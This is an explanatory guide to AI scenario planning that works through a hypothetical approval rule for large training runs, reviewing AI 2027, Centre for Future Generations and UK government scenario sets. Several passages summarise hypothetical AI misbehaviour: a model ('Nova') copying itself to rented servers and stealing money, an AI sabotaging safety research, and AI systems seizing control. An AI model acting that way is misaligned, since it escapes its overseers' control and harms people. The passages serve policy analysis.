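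No standard formula reduces the remaining combinations to a final few. The analyst can look for combinations that differ on as many parameters as possible, though with three values per parameter, at most three scenarios can differ from one another on every parameter. The analyst can also merge combinations that would produce much the same story, or let experts vote. In any case, the set should include at least one scenario with the rule and one without it.

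### Five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents five scenarios that the team developed at the Centre for Future Generations from August 2024 to April 2025. Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government reviewed the drafts, and the team deliberately excluded people with direct ties to industry.

The team began with 25 parameters that could change important decisions. It kept nine that were as causally independent as possible, and treated each as a yes-or-no question:

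- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks with more than five steps?
- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Are guardrails good enough to prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a method for keeping AI systems to their developers' goals when people can no longer judge the systems' work?
- Is the US less than a year ahead of China?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all others?
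- Are the weights of a very large model public?
- Have the US and China both launched big state projects to win the race?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed on binding limits?

The team dropped more distant causes, such as a public backlash, and consequences, such as job losses. That suits a broad study, but someone working on the approval rule would want to include the backlash, since the team expected it to make an international agreement more likely.

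Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 possible combinations of answers. The team looked at pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because governments would probably not make AI a security priority without the rapid gains such research could bring. The four exclusions that the Centre for Future Generations explains would still leave 210 combinations. The team must therefore have relied heavily on its judgement about which combinations were similar or relevant to reduce them to ten narratives.

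Two of these exclusions show how much can depend on a brief judgement. The team assumed that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be a year ahead of everyone while the US had only a narrow lead over China. This is true if the front-runner is American, but the team defined a narrow lead as less than a year, which also covers a US that is behind. The exclusion therefore removes a world with a Chinese front-runner. The team also left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more to policymakers. Anyone who judged the risk of open models by counting the scenarios would therefore overestimate it.

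The ten narratives became five scenarios with two endings each, because some of them shared an opening and separated only at a later event. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives the following accounts:

| Scenario | Main course | Two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A shortage of good data slows progress, and AI remains useful but narrow | Cheap AI spreads and people adapt (A bright winter), or hackers exploit open models (Decentralised mayhem) |
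| Big AI | A few American companies dominate with capable agents that still need supervision | Europe keeps a competitive alternative (The agent economy), or depends on companies that threaten to leave (Silicon blackmail) |
| Diplomacy | A model escapes its developer's control, and governments begin to cooperate | A treaty licenses advanced AI (Licensed utopia), or distrust wears down a pause (Unstable pause) |
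| Arms race | The US and China run secret state projects and cannot verify each other's claims | They fight over Taiwan (Hot war), or settle into an uneasy balance (Multipolar world) |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | Society reaches abundance (The cognitive revolution), or AI pursues goals of its own (Loss of control) |

The study describes these scenarios as based on two variables, the pace of progress and the concentration of development. Two axes would normally give four scenarios, but the team used these only to plot five scenarios it had already finished. Özcan and colleagues say the axes are not precisely defined and the positions are approximate.

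The Diplomacy scenario comes closest to the approval rule. In late 2027 a model called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before the authorities stop it. The alarm leads to a summit and, in one ending, to a licensing treaty by late 2031, almost three years after the deadline in the worked example. Nova's thefts would be far too small to count as a disaster in that example. The scenario assumes that public shock can move governments even when the damage is minor. The incidents of 2026 are a reason for caution about that assumption, since they had not led to an approval rule by early December.

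The team acknowledges that the outlook for AI can change in even one or two months, that its expert group may have lacked some perspectives and that some members could not take part fully. The structured feedback sessions took place in November 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model that narrowed the American lead. The timing in the Plateau scenario has already proved wrong, because its main story has progress levelling off by late 2026, when METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities. A plateau could come later, but the story would need a different cause or a new timetable.

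### Sets with a different structure

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updates a set of scenarios from 2023. For the original, the office worked with more than 70 experts and gave five uncertainties two extremes each, which made 32 combinations. Consistency checks reduced these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The update uses six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5: capability, distribution of access, security, adoption, loss of jobs and global cooperation.

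The office groups its five new scenarios by the pace of progress. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. Readers can compare scenarios with the same pace to see what else matters. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Open Frontier scores higher for distribution (5 against 3) and lower for security (2 against 4), because criminals also use the widely available models.

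That fits a tension between openness and control, but Take-Off does not. It is weak on both distribution and security, since access to the best systems is narrow and the systems still resist human control. Separate scales can represent this outcome, which a single axis from openness to control cannot, although they take longer to explain.

The two studies also treat policy differently. The Centre for Future Generations includes governments' decisions in its stories, which helps a reader imagine how an approval rule might come about. The Government Office for Science leaves out new British policy so that officials can test their own plans against its scenarios. These scenarios could help a ministry judge how a British approval rule would perform, but not whether Britain will adopt one.

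*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, uses a single dimension, the pace of AI progress. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and each scenario has two variants, such as an AI that is highly capable on a computer but poor at controlling robots. The scenarios are clear and easy to compare with test results, but they leave out governments' responses.

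Hobbs and colleagues, using evidence up to October 2025, still considered it plausible that AI in 2030 would be about as capable as it was then. Eight months later, even the lowest capability score in the British set represented systems substantially better than those available at the time. The organisations may have judged differently, but the difference is a reason to check which uncertainties are still open before reusing an old set of scenarios.

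The sets are also less independent than they look. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' study, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The inclusion of a rapid take-off scenario by all these groups is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the idea separately.

### What two axes leave out

A matrix can leave out an uncertainty that matters more than either axis. In Too Close to Stop, the two countries might agree on matching rules if they could verify each other's training runs, and refuse if they could not. Verification is not an axis, so both cases fall in the same corner. After drafting the scenarios, the analyst should check whether the most important omitted uncertainty would reverse any of the endings. If so, the analyst can replace an axis or write two scenarios for that corner.

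Scenarios set at the corners also exaggerate, because most real outcomes would be milder than the four stories. If two independent quantities are spread evenly along their scales, only a quarter of outcomes have both quantities in the top or bottom quarter of their scales. The disaster and the near tie avoid this problem because every possible future falls on one side or the other of each threshold. But a threshold distorts in a different way, by putting an accident that costs $101 million in the same category as one that costs $50 billion.

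*Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006) observed professional futurists at work and did not find that axes help a group bring its different views together, although advocates often say they do. Three uses of the axes coexisted: as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" and a "foundation". People can thus agree on two axes without agreeing on their purpose. This can easily cause confusion. A reader could, for instance, mistake the Centre for Future Generations' map for the method that produced the scenarios.

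### The dispute over probabilities

None of the three AI studies gives its scenarios probabilities. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of research on scenarios, states the traditional view that scenarios are not forecasts. The Government Office for Science says that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to focus on the decisions that lead to each outcome.

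The best argument for leaving probabilities out is that a minister who sees 35% beside one scenario and 15% beside another may prepare only for the first, which can defeat the purpose of the exercise. The figures might also rest on little evidence, and the minister's own decisions could change them. The British scenarios are also not mutually exclusive, and the office expects the real future to contain elements of each, so it would make little sense to divide 100% among them.

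The best argument for including probabilities is that people cannot act without judging likelihood. Suppose training inspectors early costs a ministry 10 million euros and saves it 40 million if the approval rule is adopted. On cost alone, early training is worthwhile only if the probability of the rule is above 0.25. A ministry that trains early is acting as if the probability is that high, even if nobody has written down a number. Writing down the estimate at least lets others question it and compare it with what happens.

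Scenario teams also express likelihood in words. Every team that discards "implausible" combinations has judged some futures too unlikely to include. The Centre for Future Generations says that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", but gives no likelihoods for its own scenarios. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian report on an exercise in spring 2025, urges governments to act on the most challenging scenarios partly because of their "increasing plausibility". Readers may take such a phrase to mean 5% or 50%, and nobody can later check whether it was right.

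The case for including probabilities is stronger when the scenarios have checkable boundaries. More data can reduce, if not remove, some of the uncertainty that the British office describes, such as how capable AI will become. The four corners of the approval-rule matrix cover every possibility without overlapping, so a panel can give them probabilities that add up to 1. Each probability applies to a whole corner, and the full story set there is far less likely than the corner itself. To guard against the conjunction fallacy, the panel should give its estimates before it reads the stories.

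## Writing the course of events before and after the focal event

Each corner of the approval-rule matrix describes the world only at the end of 2027. To turn a corner into a scenario, the analyst writes a dated chain of events that leads to the rule or its failure. The chain should continue for some months after the rule takes effect or fails, because a ministry needs to know what the rule does as well as whether it passes.

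Every step in the chain of events needs an actor, a motive, a means and a date. "Pressure for regulation grows" lacks all four. A better step is "In May 2027 a Senate committee chair who wants to be re-elected uses her power to summon witnesses and questions the developer's chief executive", because a reader who knows the Senate can object to any of these details. Dates are especially useful for finding mistakes, since each step can be sensible and the whole chain can still take longer than the time available.

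### Forward, backward or from a fork

The analyst can write forward from the present by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* this way. Each step starts from a situation the analyst has already described, so it is fairly easy to check whether the actors have good reasons for what they do.

However, a story written forward may never reach the focal event. It may also be too calm, as Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario. If some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome each month will describe two uneventful years, even though the chance of two such years is only 0.97²⁴, or 48%.

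In backcasting, the analyst assumes that the rule is in force on 31 December 2028, asks what must have happened just before, and works back to the present. Suppose an American authority needs nine months to hire inspectors and write its procedures. Congress then has to pass the law by the end of March 2028. If a bill takes eight months to pass, someone has to introduce it by the end of July 2027. If the disaster happened in November 2027, legislators would have to rush a new bill through or revive an old one. Backcasting is good at exposing such constraints, but a writer who knows that the rule will pass may overlook people who would try to block it.

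In branching, the analyst writes one opening and continues it in two or more ways. The continuations share a past, so readers can trace their differences to the point where they split. But branching can make a single decision seem to determine everything that follows.

For the approval rule, the analyst can backcast to find the latest possible date for each step, write forward to check the motives, and place a fork at the last step that could plausibly go either way.

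### The approval rule, adopted and missed

Both of these illustrative chains belong to Brakes, the scenario with a disaster and a clear leader.

In April 2027 an American developer hurries to match a rival's product and connects an AI agent to a payment network, where the agent's errors cost shops $400 million. In June senators introduce an approval bill to show voters they are responding. Two developers that trail the market leader support it because it would slow the leader too. In December Congress attaches the bill to the annual defence act, and Trump signs the act because he wants its military programmes and because the US is well ahead of China. The Commerce Department uses money from the act to hire inspectors, and from 1 October 2028 the largest training runs need its permission. The first developer applies in November. Officials fear blame for another accident, so they spend five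 months on tests.

In the nearest chain in which the rule fails, events are the same until the summer of 2028. By then the accident has left the news and the department has hired only half of its inspectors. Developers that want to avoid delays ask for more time, and in August the department uses a clause in the act to postpone the start of the rule to 1 April 2029. When the original deadline passes, the act is law but the rule is not yet in force. Developers start their largest runs before April, so no inspector examines the plans for the most powerful models of 2029.

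The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties makes the second chain believable. The trailing developers' motive comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. In Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), an interview about scenario writing, he says that while writing an earlier scenario, he noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would have a reason to call for regulation.

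### Building *AI 2027*

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the result and started again. Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The exercises produced ideas that the authors had missed. In one game, players used advanced AI to design reliable lie detectors. The US and China could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which allowed them to reach an agreement that neither side would otherwise have trusted. The president also used the detectors to test people's loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup.

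The theft of an American AI model in early 2027 is a good example of a complete step. Chinese intelligence agencies want the model because China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power and is falling behind on algorithms. They have spies and skilled hackers, and the fictional company OpenBrain, which owns the model, cannot yet protect its systems against a state.

Later that year, OpenBrain's AI does most of the company's research, and staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety work. An employee resigns and leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of government officials and company leaders then votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits depending on the result. If the committee votes to continue the race, AI systems with goals of their own gain control and kill nearly everyone in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design, which works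 even though nobody had time to confirm that it would.

The authors wrote the race ending first and considered it more likely. They added the other to show what success might look like, and because a single ending might have made them seem too certain. Lifland told AXRP that they also tried to write a hopeful ending in which safety research needs more than two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic. They learned from the attempt how much their good outcome depended on luck.

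The supporting forecasts covered computing power, security, the goals an AI might develop, the date of each milestone, and the "takeoff" from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task). The team put the computing forecast into the story almost directly. For the AI's goals, it listed several hypotheses and chose the one it thought most likely, although Lifland remembers giving that one a probability of only about 10% or 20%. The forecasts of dates and takeoff came late and mainly explained reasoning the team had already used, since moving the story by a year would have meant rewriting much of it.

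*AI 2027* had no comparable forecast for politics and drew on the best guesses of congressional staff and policy experts. Kokotajlo recalls that an early draft assumed California would pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The bill failed, and the published story contains practically no meaningful regulation. Anyone using *AI 2027* to study the approval rule is therefore relying on one of its least researched parts.

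### Grading the first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the start of their story with what happened. They found that most descriptive predictions were on schedule but that measurable progress was slower than predicted. Their table includes SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
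| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Dividing the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace for each measurable prediction gave an overall result of about 0.65. This result was averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given 0.75. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

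The pace can be used to adjust the story's dates. In the story, takeoff lasts from the beginning to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. If events move at 0.65 of the predicted pace, takeoff starts after 32 months and ends after 51, so it runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a later range, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

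Kokotajlo and colleagues graded their own predictions, though they published the individual results and chose a less flattering average than they could have. A bigger limitation is that most of the graded predictions extend existing trends, and nobody can yet check the theft, the committee vote or either ending. They also considered the forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, so a good grade for 2025 is weak evidence for the rest of the forecast.

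The AI 2027 team's forecasts for AGI have moved less than some headlines suggested. At publication, 2027 was the year they considered most likely for AGI. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, was 2028 and later moved to 2030. A median is later than the most likely year when a forecaster gives some weight to much later dates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians. Lifland told AXRP that recent progress might bring the dates somewhat closer again.

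The August forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so an analyst who uses them as a baseline must add any delay from an approval rule separately.

### The dispute over the timeline model

In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a detailed attack on the model behind the scenario's dates. One version assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, even an unlimited number of doublings takes only:

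T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. Reaching a target ten doublings away takes 26 months, and reaching one twenty doublings away takes 35. Ten doublings are roughly a factor of 1,000, so a thousandfold error in the starting horizon would shift the date by nine months, compared with 40 months if the doubling time were constant. titotal objected that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the answer and that there was little evidence for that shape.

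The argument given for this kind of curve is that an AI able to do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI arrives by some finite date, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it does not establish the 10% figure or that the acceleration has already begun.

Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical points and changed the model, but he thought the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. He said a significant change in the acceleration parameter can still affect the later model's results a lot, so the objection remains important.

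The authors also admitted that a graph they had shared contained an error, and correcting it makes the forecast look more accurate. By early 2026, METR's measure of the tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the faulty graph.

titotal's critique does not show that 2027 was a bad guess, because the team had taken the year from Kokotajlo's judgement before it built the model. For the same reason, readers should not treat the model as independent confirmation of the year.

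### Does the story make its ending seem inevitable?

Saffron Huang, a researcher on AI's effects on society at Anthropic, makes a different objection in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She argues that the smooth narrative and its authors' credentials make the future look as if it will simply happen to people. In the scenario, companies throughout the economy adopt AI as soon as it is good enough, although real managers often hesitate. Researchers who fear that AI will deceive them let it take over safety research without adequate checks. Then a committee vote of six to four decides whether humanity survives. Huang wants the scenario to show where people could change the outcome.

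Kokotajlo replied that the exact scenario is extremely unlikely and is only one branch in a tree of possible futures. The team held a contest for alternative scenarios to fill in more of the tree, but received only about 15 entries, most of them poor. He also told Huang that recommendations would make more sense once readers understood where the world was heading by default. Huang thought the team could have waited and published the scenario and the recommendations together.

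The recommendations came in July 2026, 15 months after the original story. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) summarises the new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the US and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, which delays superintelligence until 2040 and leaves a decade for safety research.

AI 2027 did state its uncertainty, so Huang's criticism applies more to the story's effect than to its stated claims. Lifland concedes that the title contributed to readers' focusing on dates more than the team had expected. A writer can also test some of Huang's complaints step by step. If nobody in the story has a convincing reason to skip a safety check, the writer needs to supply one or change the step.

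### Starting from a future worth wanting

The Foresight Institute published two scenarios in 2025 that start from futures people might want. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers developed them through expert interviews and several rounds of feedback, and Huang was among the contributors.

In the Tool AI pathway, people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI through powerful systems that have little ability to act on their own. In the d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway, many groups develop technologies that help people coordinate and protect themselves, so progress depends less on central control. The institute chose these pathways because people often mention them but rarely work out the details.

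Each pathway only has to be plausible under certain conditions, so a wrong date damages it less than it would damage *AI 2027*, which aimed for predictive accuracy. However, a pathway may depend on conditions that nobody has enough reason to create. For example, a developer that earns money from independent agents would need a reason to sell less independent tools instead. The approval rule could provide that reason, but the writer would then have to explain who passed the rule.

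The institute and Metaculus also published questions about important milestones in both pathways, so forecasters can judge individual steps without accepting or rejecting a whole scenario.

### Why detail misleads

Suppose a full account of how the approval rule follows the disaster in Brakes has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.9 given the steps before it. The whole account then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so at least one step is probably wrong even though each is likely given the steps before it.

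The rule is still more likely than not in Brakes, where the panel's figures give it a probability of 0.61. An analyst who used 0.35 would underestimate it, because that figure covers only this course of events. The other 0.26 comes from different ways of reaching the rule. For instance, a committee might block the bill, and a governor might then persuade the president to support a different one.

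Readers usually make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who was deeply concerned about discrimination. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

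Professional forecasters made a similar mistake at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension. Each group saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction.

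Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made fewer such errors when they thought about how many people out of 100 fitted each description. An analyst can likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures the rule comes into force, and in how many of those it follows a disaster.

Asking for more scenarios can also lead people to assign probabilities that are too high. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported exercises in which experts considered possible futures for Canada and Japan. When they broke broad outcomes down into more specific scenarios, they raised their probabilities for many of them, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers Tetlock called foxes, who were usually the better forecasters, because they were good at seeing how different outcomes could happen and so judged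 too many of them likely.

The same thing could happen with the approval rule. A panel might give the rule 0.30 and no rule 0.70, then estimate the separate ways each could come about:

| Outcome | Separate estimates | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | After a disaster 0.22, through the EU 0.12, through a treaty 0.06, some other way 0.05 | 0.45 |
| No rule | No bill passes 0.50, a law starts too late 0.20, voluntary audits replace it 0.15 | 0.85 |

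The total is 1.30. If the analyst had broken down only the first outcome, the rule's probability would appear to have risen from 0.30 to 0.45 without any new evidence. The analyst should therefore break down both outcomes, show the panel the total, and ask which estimates to lower. Dividing every estimate by 1.30 would give the rule a probability of 0.35, but this assumes the experts exaggerated every estimate by the same proportion.

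### When a scenario changes its own chances

Like a published baseline, a published scenario can make its event more or less likely. If a ministry publishes Brakes, legislators may prepare a bill to pass soon after an accident, which would make the approval rule more likely. Developers may prepare an offer of voluntary audits, which would make the rule less likely. They may also take more care with payment networks and prevent the accident.

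*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls this reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts can speed up AI development by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones can slow it by discouraging investment. The RAND report's main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip grows at a steady exponential rate. The chip industry used it as a shared plan, and companies worked to keep pace with it because they expected their competitors to.

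Reflexivity also makes it harder to choose a number. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.40 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability p leads to precautions that lower the true figure by 0.3p. If the ministry publishes 0.40, the probability falls to 0.28, and the forecast is wrong because people believed it. The only figure that is still right after publication satisfies:

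p = 0.40 − 0.3p

which gives p = 0.31. If the forecast instead made developers hurry and raised the probability by 0.3p, publishing 0.40 would raise the true figure to 0.52, and the figure that is still right after publication would be 0.57. A ministry rarely knows the size of the response, or even its direction. If no disaster follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the warning may have worked.

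There is better evidence that AI scenarios reach people than that they change decisions. Millions of people, including US Vice President Vance, read *AI 2027*, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Lifland believes the scenario has drawn people into AI safety. None of this shows that a government or company acted differently because of the scenario.

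Kokotajlo takes the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy seriously. He worries that AI companies will use the scenario to raise money, and will cite the race with China it depicts as a reason to cut corners on safety. He argues that the companies would find another excuse without it, and that the public needs to know about the danger to avoid it. This argument depends on the public being easier to influence than the companies, which may be true, but he does not demonstrate it.

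Sun also asked whether AI systems might learn to seek control from stories like *AI 2027* in their training data. Kokotajlo agreed that developers should remove such stories. But he said that if a system would take over because it had read one, its developer should not trust it even after removing the stories.

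## Using the scenarios: indicators, triggers and tests of policy

A ministry can use its finished scenarios to watch for signs of which one is developing and to test how a policy would fare in each.

### Choosing signs and updating on them

An indicator is an observation, agreed in advance, that is evidence for one scenario over another because it is more likely to appear in that scenario. Nearly every large AI company will publish a statement about safety in 2027 whether or not the approval rule is on its way, so such a statement doesn't help distinguish the scenarios. A legislative committee's vote for an approval bill is more useful.

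Suppose the panel expects such a vote by the end of March 2028 in 60% of the futures in which the rule arrives and in 20% of those in which it does not. The vote is then three times as likely with the rule as without it, so it triples the odds:

(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.60 / 0.20) = 1.29

These odds correspond to a probability of 0.56. A March without a vote is also evidence. It has a probability of 40% with the rule and 80% without it, so it would halve the original odds and lower the probability to 0.18. Analysts easily overlook this kind of evidence because no event draws their attention to it, so each indicator needs a deadline.

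The two percentages are judgements, and with 50% and 25% instead, the vote would raise the probability only to 0.46. The panel should write down its figures before the vote, because afterwards many people will remember having expected it.

An indicator can also save money. In the earlier example, training inspectors early costs 10 million euros and saves 40 million if the rule passes. At a probability of 0.30, the expected gain is 2 million. If the ministry instead waits until the end of March and trains inspectors only after a vote, there is a 32% chance that it will train them, with an expected gain of 12.5 million. Waiting is then worth 4 million on average, so it is the better choice, provided inspectors who start training in April are still ready in time.

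When two signs have a common cause, it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a committee approves the bill and a large developer then opens an office to prepare applications. The panel gives the office the same probabilities as the vote, 60% in futures with the rule and 20% in futures without it. Tripling the odds twice would raise the rule's probability to 0.79. But the developer probably opened the office because of the vote. If developers always open an office after a vote and never otherwise, the office adds no information and the probability stays at 0.56. Suppose instead that an office follows a vote 90% of the time in futures with the rule and 75% of the time in futures without it. The office then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.61. For each new sign, the analyst should ask how likely it was given the signs already seen.

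Some indicators clearly distinguish the scenarios but barely change the probability of the focal event. For example, suppose testers find in mid-2027 that the best Chinese model matches an American one released less than three months earlier. The panel expects this in 70% of futures with a near tie and 20% of those with a clear leader.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes (disaster, clear leader) | 0.20 | 0.09 |
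| Too Close to Stop (disaster, near tie) | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Quiet Lead (no disaster, clear leader) | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Photo Finish (no disaster, near tie) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Approval rule | 0.30 | 0.25 |

An official who plans for the rule would change little after this news, while one who protects models from theft would have good reason to act.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* ties its indicators to disagreements between experts. Tests of unfamiliar reasoning problems help show whether current methods are sufficient for AGI, productivity statistics help show how quickly AI spreads through the economy, and the share of research that is automated helps show whether AI will speed up its own development. A panel split into camps can likewise choose indicators for which the camps predict different results.

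### Two triggers from RAND

A trigger is an indicator value at which someone takes a decision prepared in advance. For example, the RAND report recommends that planners revise the assumptions behind their slow-progress scenarios if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if they have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

The report also advises against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and earned top scores on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a threshold means once a system has crossed it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. A ministry could instead use a trigger to call a meeting within two weeks, where officials either adopt a draft decision or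 record why they reject it.

Outside testers can check the software trigger on any model they have access to, but a developer may use a model internally for months before anyone else sees it. If a project of several weeks means at least 80 hours of skilled human work, extending METR's November 2025 value along the three earlier baselines puts the trigger in early November 2026, March 2027 or February 2028. The date from the fastest baseline has already passed, but METR's older tasks could not confirm a horizon above 16 hours. The dates also assume only a 50% chance of success on tasks of that length.

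The trigger looks further away in real work, because OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks in October. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they did complete needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The ministry should decide in advance whether success on tests is enough to count as reaching the trigger. If the trigger is reached, the ministry could bring forward its security measures and ask the panel again about a disaster, because an agent that works unsupervised for weeks can do more damage before anyone notices.

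Anthropic has published two measures relevant to the research trigger. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), it reported that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had therefore passed the trigger when measured by share of code, but was about halfway to it when measured by the share of work Claude led. That second share was rising fast, though Anthropic used its own models to estimate it.

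Even a reliable figure above 50% would not prove that progress had sped up. As the RAND report points out, developers may need more automation just to maintain the current pace. The report recommends that developers record automation in a standard format they could later share with regulators. Each company has a reason to withhold its figures, which could help competitors or attract regulation, so the report suggests agreements between companies or with governments.

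If the research trigger is reached, the ministry could start reviewing its scenarios every month. It could also reconsider the three-month cutoff for a near tie, because a three-month lead would matter more if research were faster. It should also ask whether a rule on new training runs still covers the main danger when existing models do most of the research.

A trigger must come early enough to leave time to act. Suppose the ministry needs nine months to hire inspectors and wants them ready when AI can complete 80-hour projects. If AI's time horizon, the length of project it can complete, doubles every four months, it grows almost fivefold in nine months, so hiring should start when the horizon reaches about 17 hours. Hiring should start at 9 or 10 hours if the doubling time is 89 days, and at 32 hours if it is 207 days. In May 2026 METR estimated one model's horizon at 16 hours or more,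 so if the horizon doubles every four months, the ministry should have started hiring at about that time.

Some policies do not need this kind of trigger. The RAND report recommends supporting AI research continuously and adjusting labour policy to observed effects on jobs. However, retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so a government that starts them only after mass layoffs will be too late.

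### One proposal in four scenarios

To test a policy, the analyst places it in each scenario and asks how every important actor would respond. Suppose the ministry wants to train 50 inspectors now and offer to examine the plans for any of the largest training runs within 30 days, though developers may decline the offer.

| Scenario | What happens | Where the proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Developers accept in the hope of avoiding a law | Legislators cite the inspections as a reason to drop the approval bill |
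| Too Close to Stop | Only the most cautious developers accept | Inspectors never see the riskiest runs |
| Quiet Lead | Most developers can afford 30 days and accept | Without a disaster, the finance ministry cuts the budget and inspectors leave for industry |
| Photo Finish | Developers fear that spies will steal their plans from the ministry | Almost nobody accepts |

Better security would help in Photo Finish, and a budget fixed for three years would help in Quiet Lead. Neither would help much in Too Close to Stop, where a developer gains time by declining inspection. The ministry could reserve government contracts for developers that accept inspection, then test the revised proposal against all four scenarios again. In Brakes, officials who want the approval rule would regret losing the bill, but those who only want safer training runs might be satisfied with the result.

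*Improving scenario methodology* (Wright, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) describes a chart by Lehr and colleagues that compares how well a strategy meets an organisation's objectives with how robust it is across scenarios. A policy that scores 9, 9, 1 and 1 out of 10 across four scenarios has the same average as one that scores 5 in each. The uneven policy is attractive if the ministry can abandon it quickly when a bad scenario develops, but dangerous otherwise. Top managers in two case studies found the chart acceptable, but this does not show that their strategies improved.

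### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed a more demanding test for a single plan. The plan's supporters must write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. The purpose is to find weaknesses in that plan, rather than to prepare people for several futures as scenario planning does.

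Some plans are little more than an appeal to popular values. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may not have worked out who would control it. Other plans rely on a bad analogy, such as retraining office workers because retraining helped after earlier waves of automation. AGI might also be able to do the new jobs. Supporters may also pursue a goal without considering what comes after it. The writer Gwern asks those who want the US to beat China to AGI what the US would do with a lead of perhaps one year.

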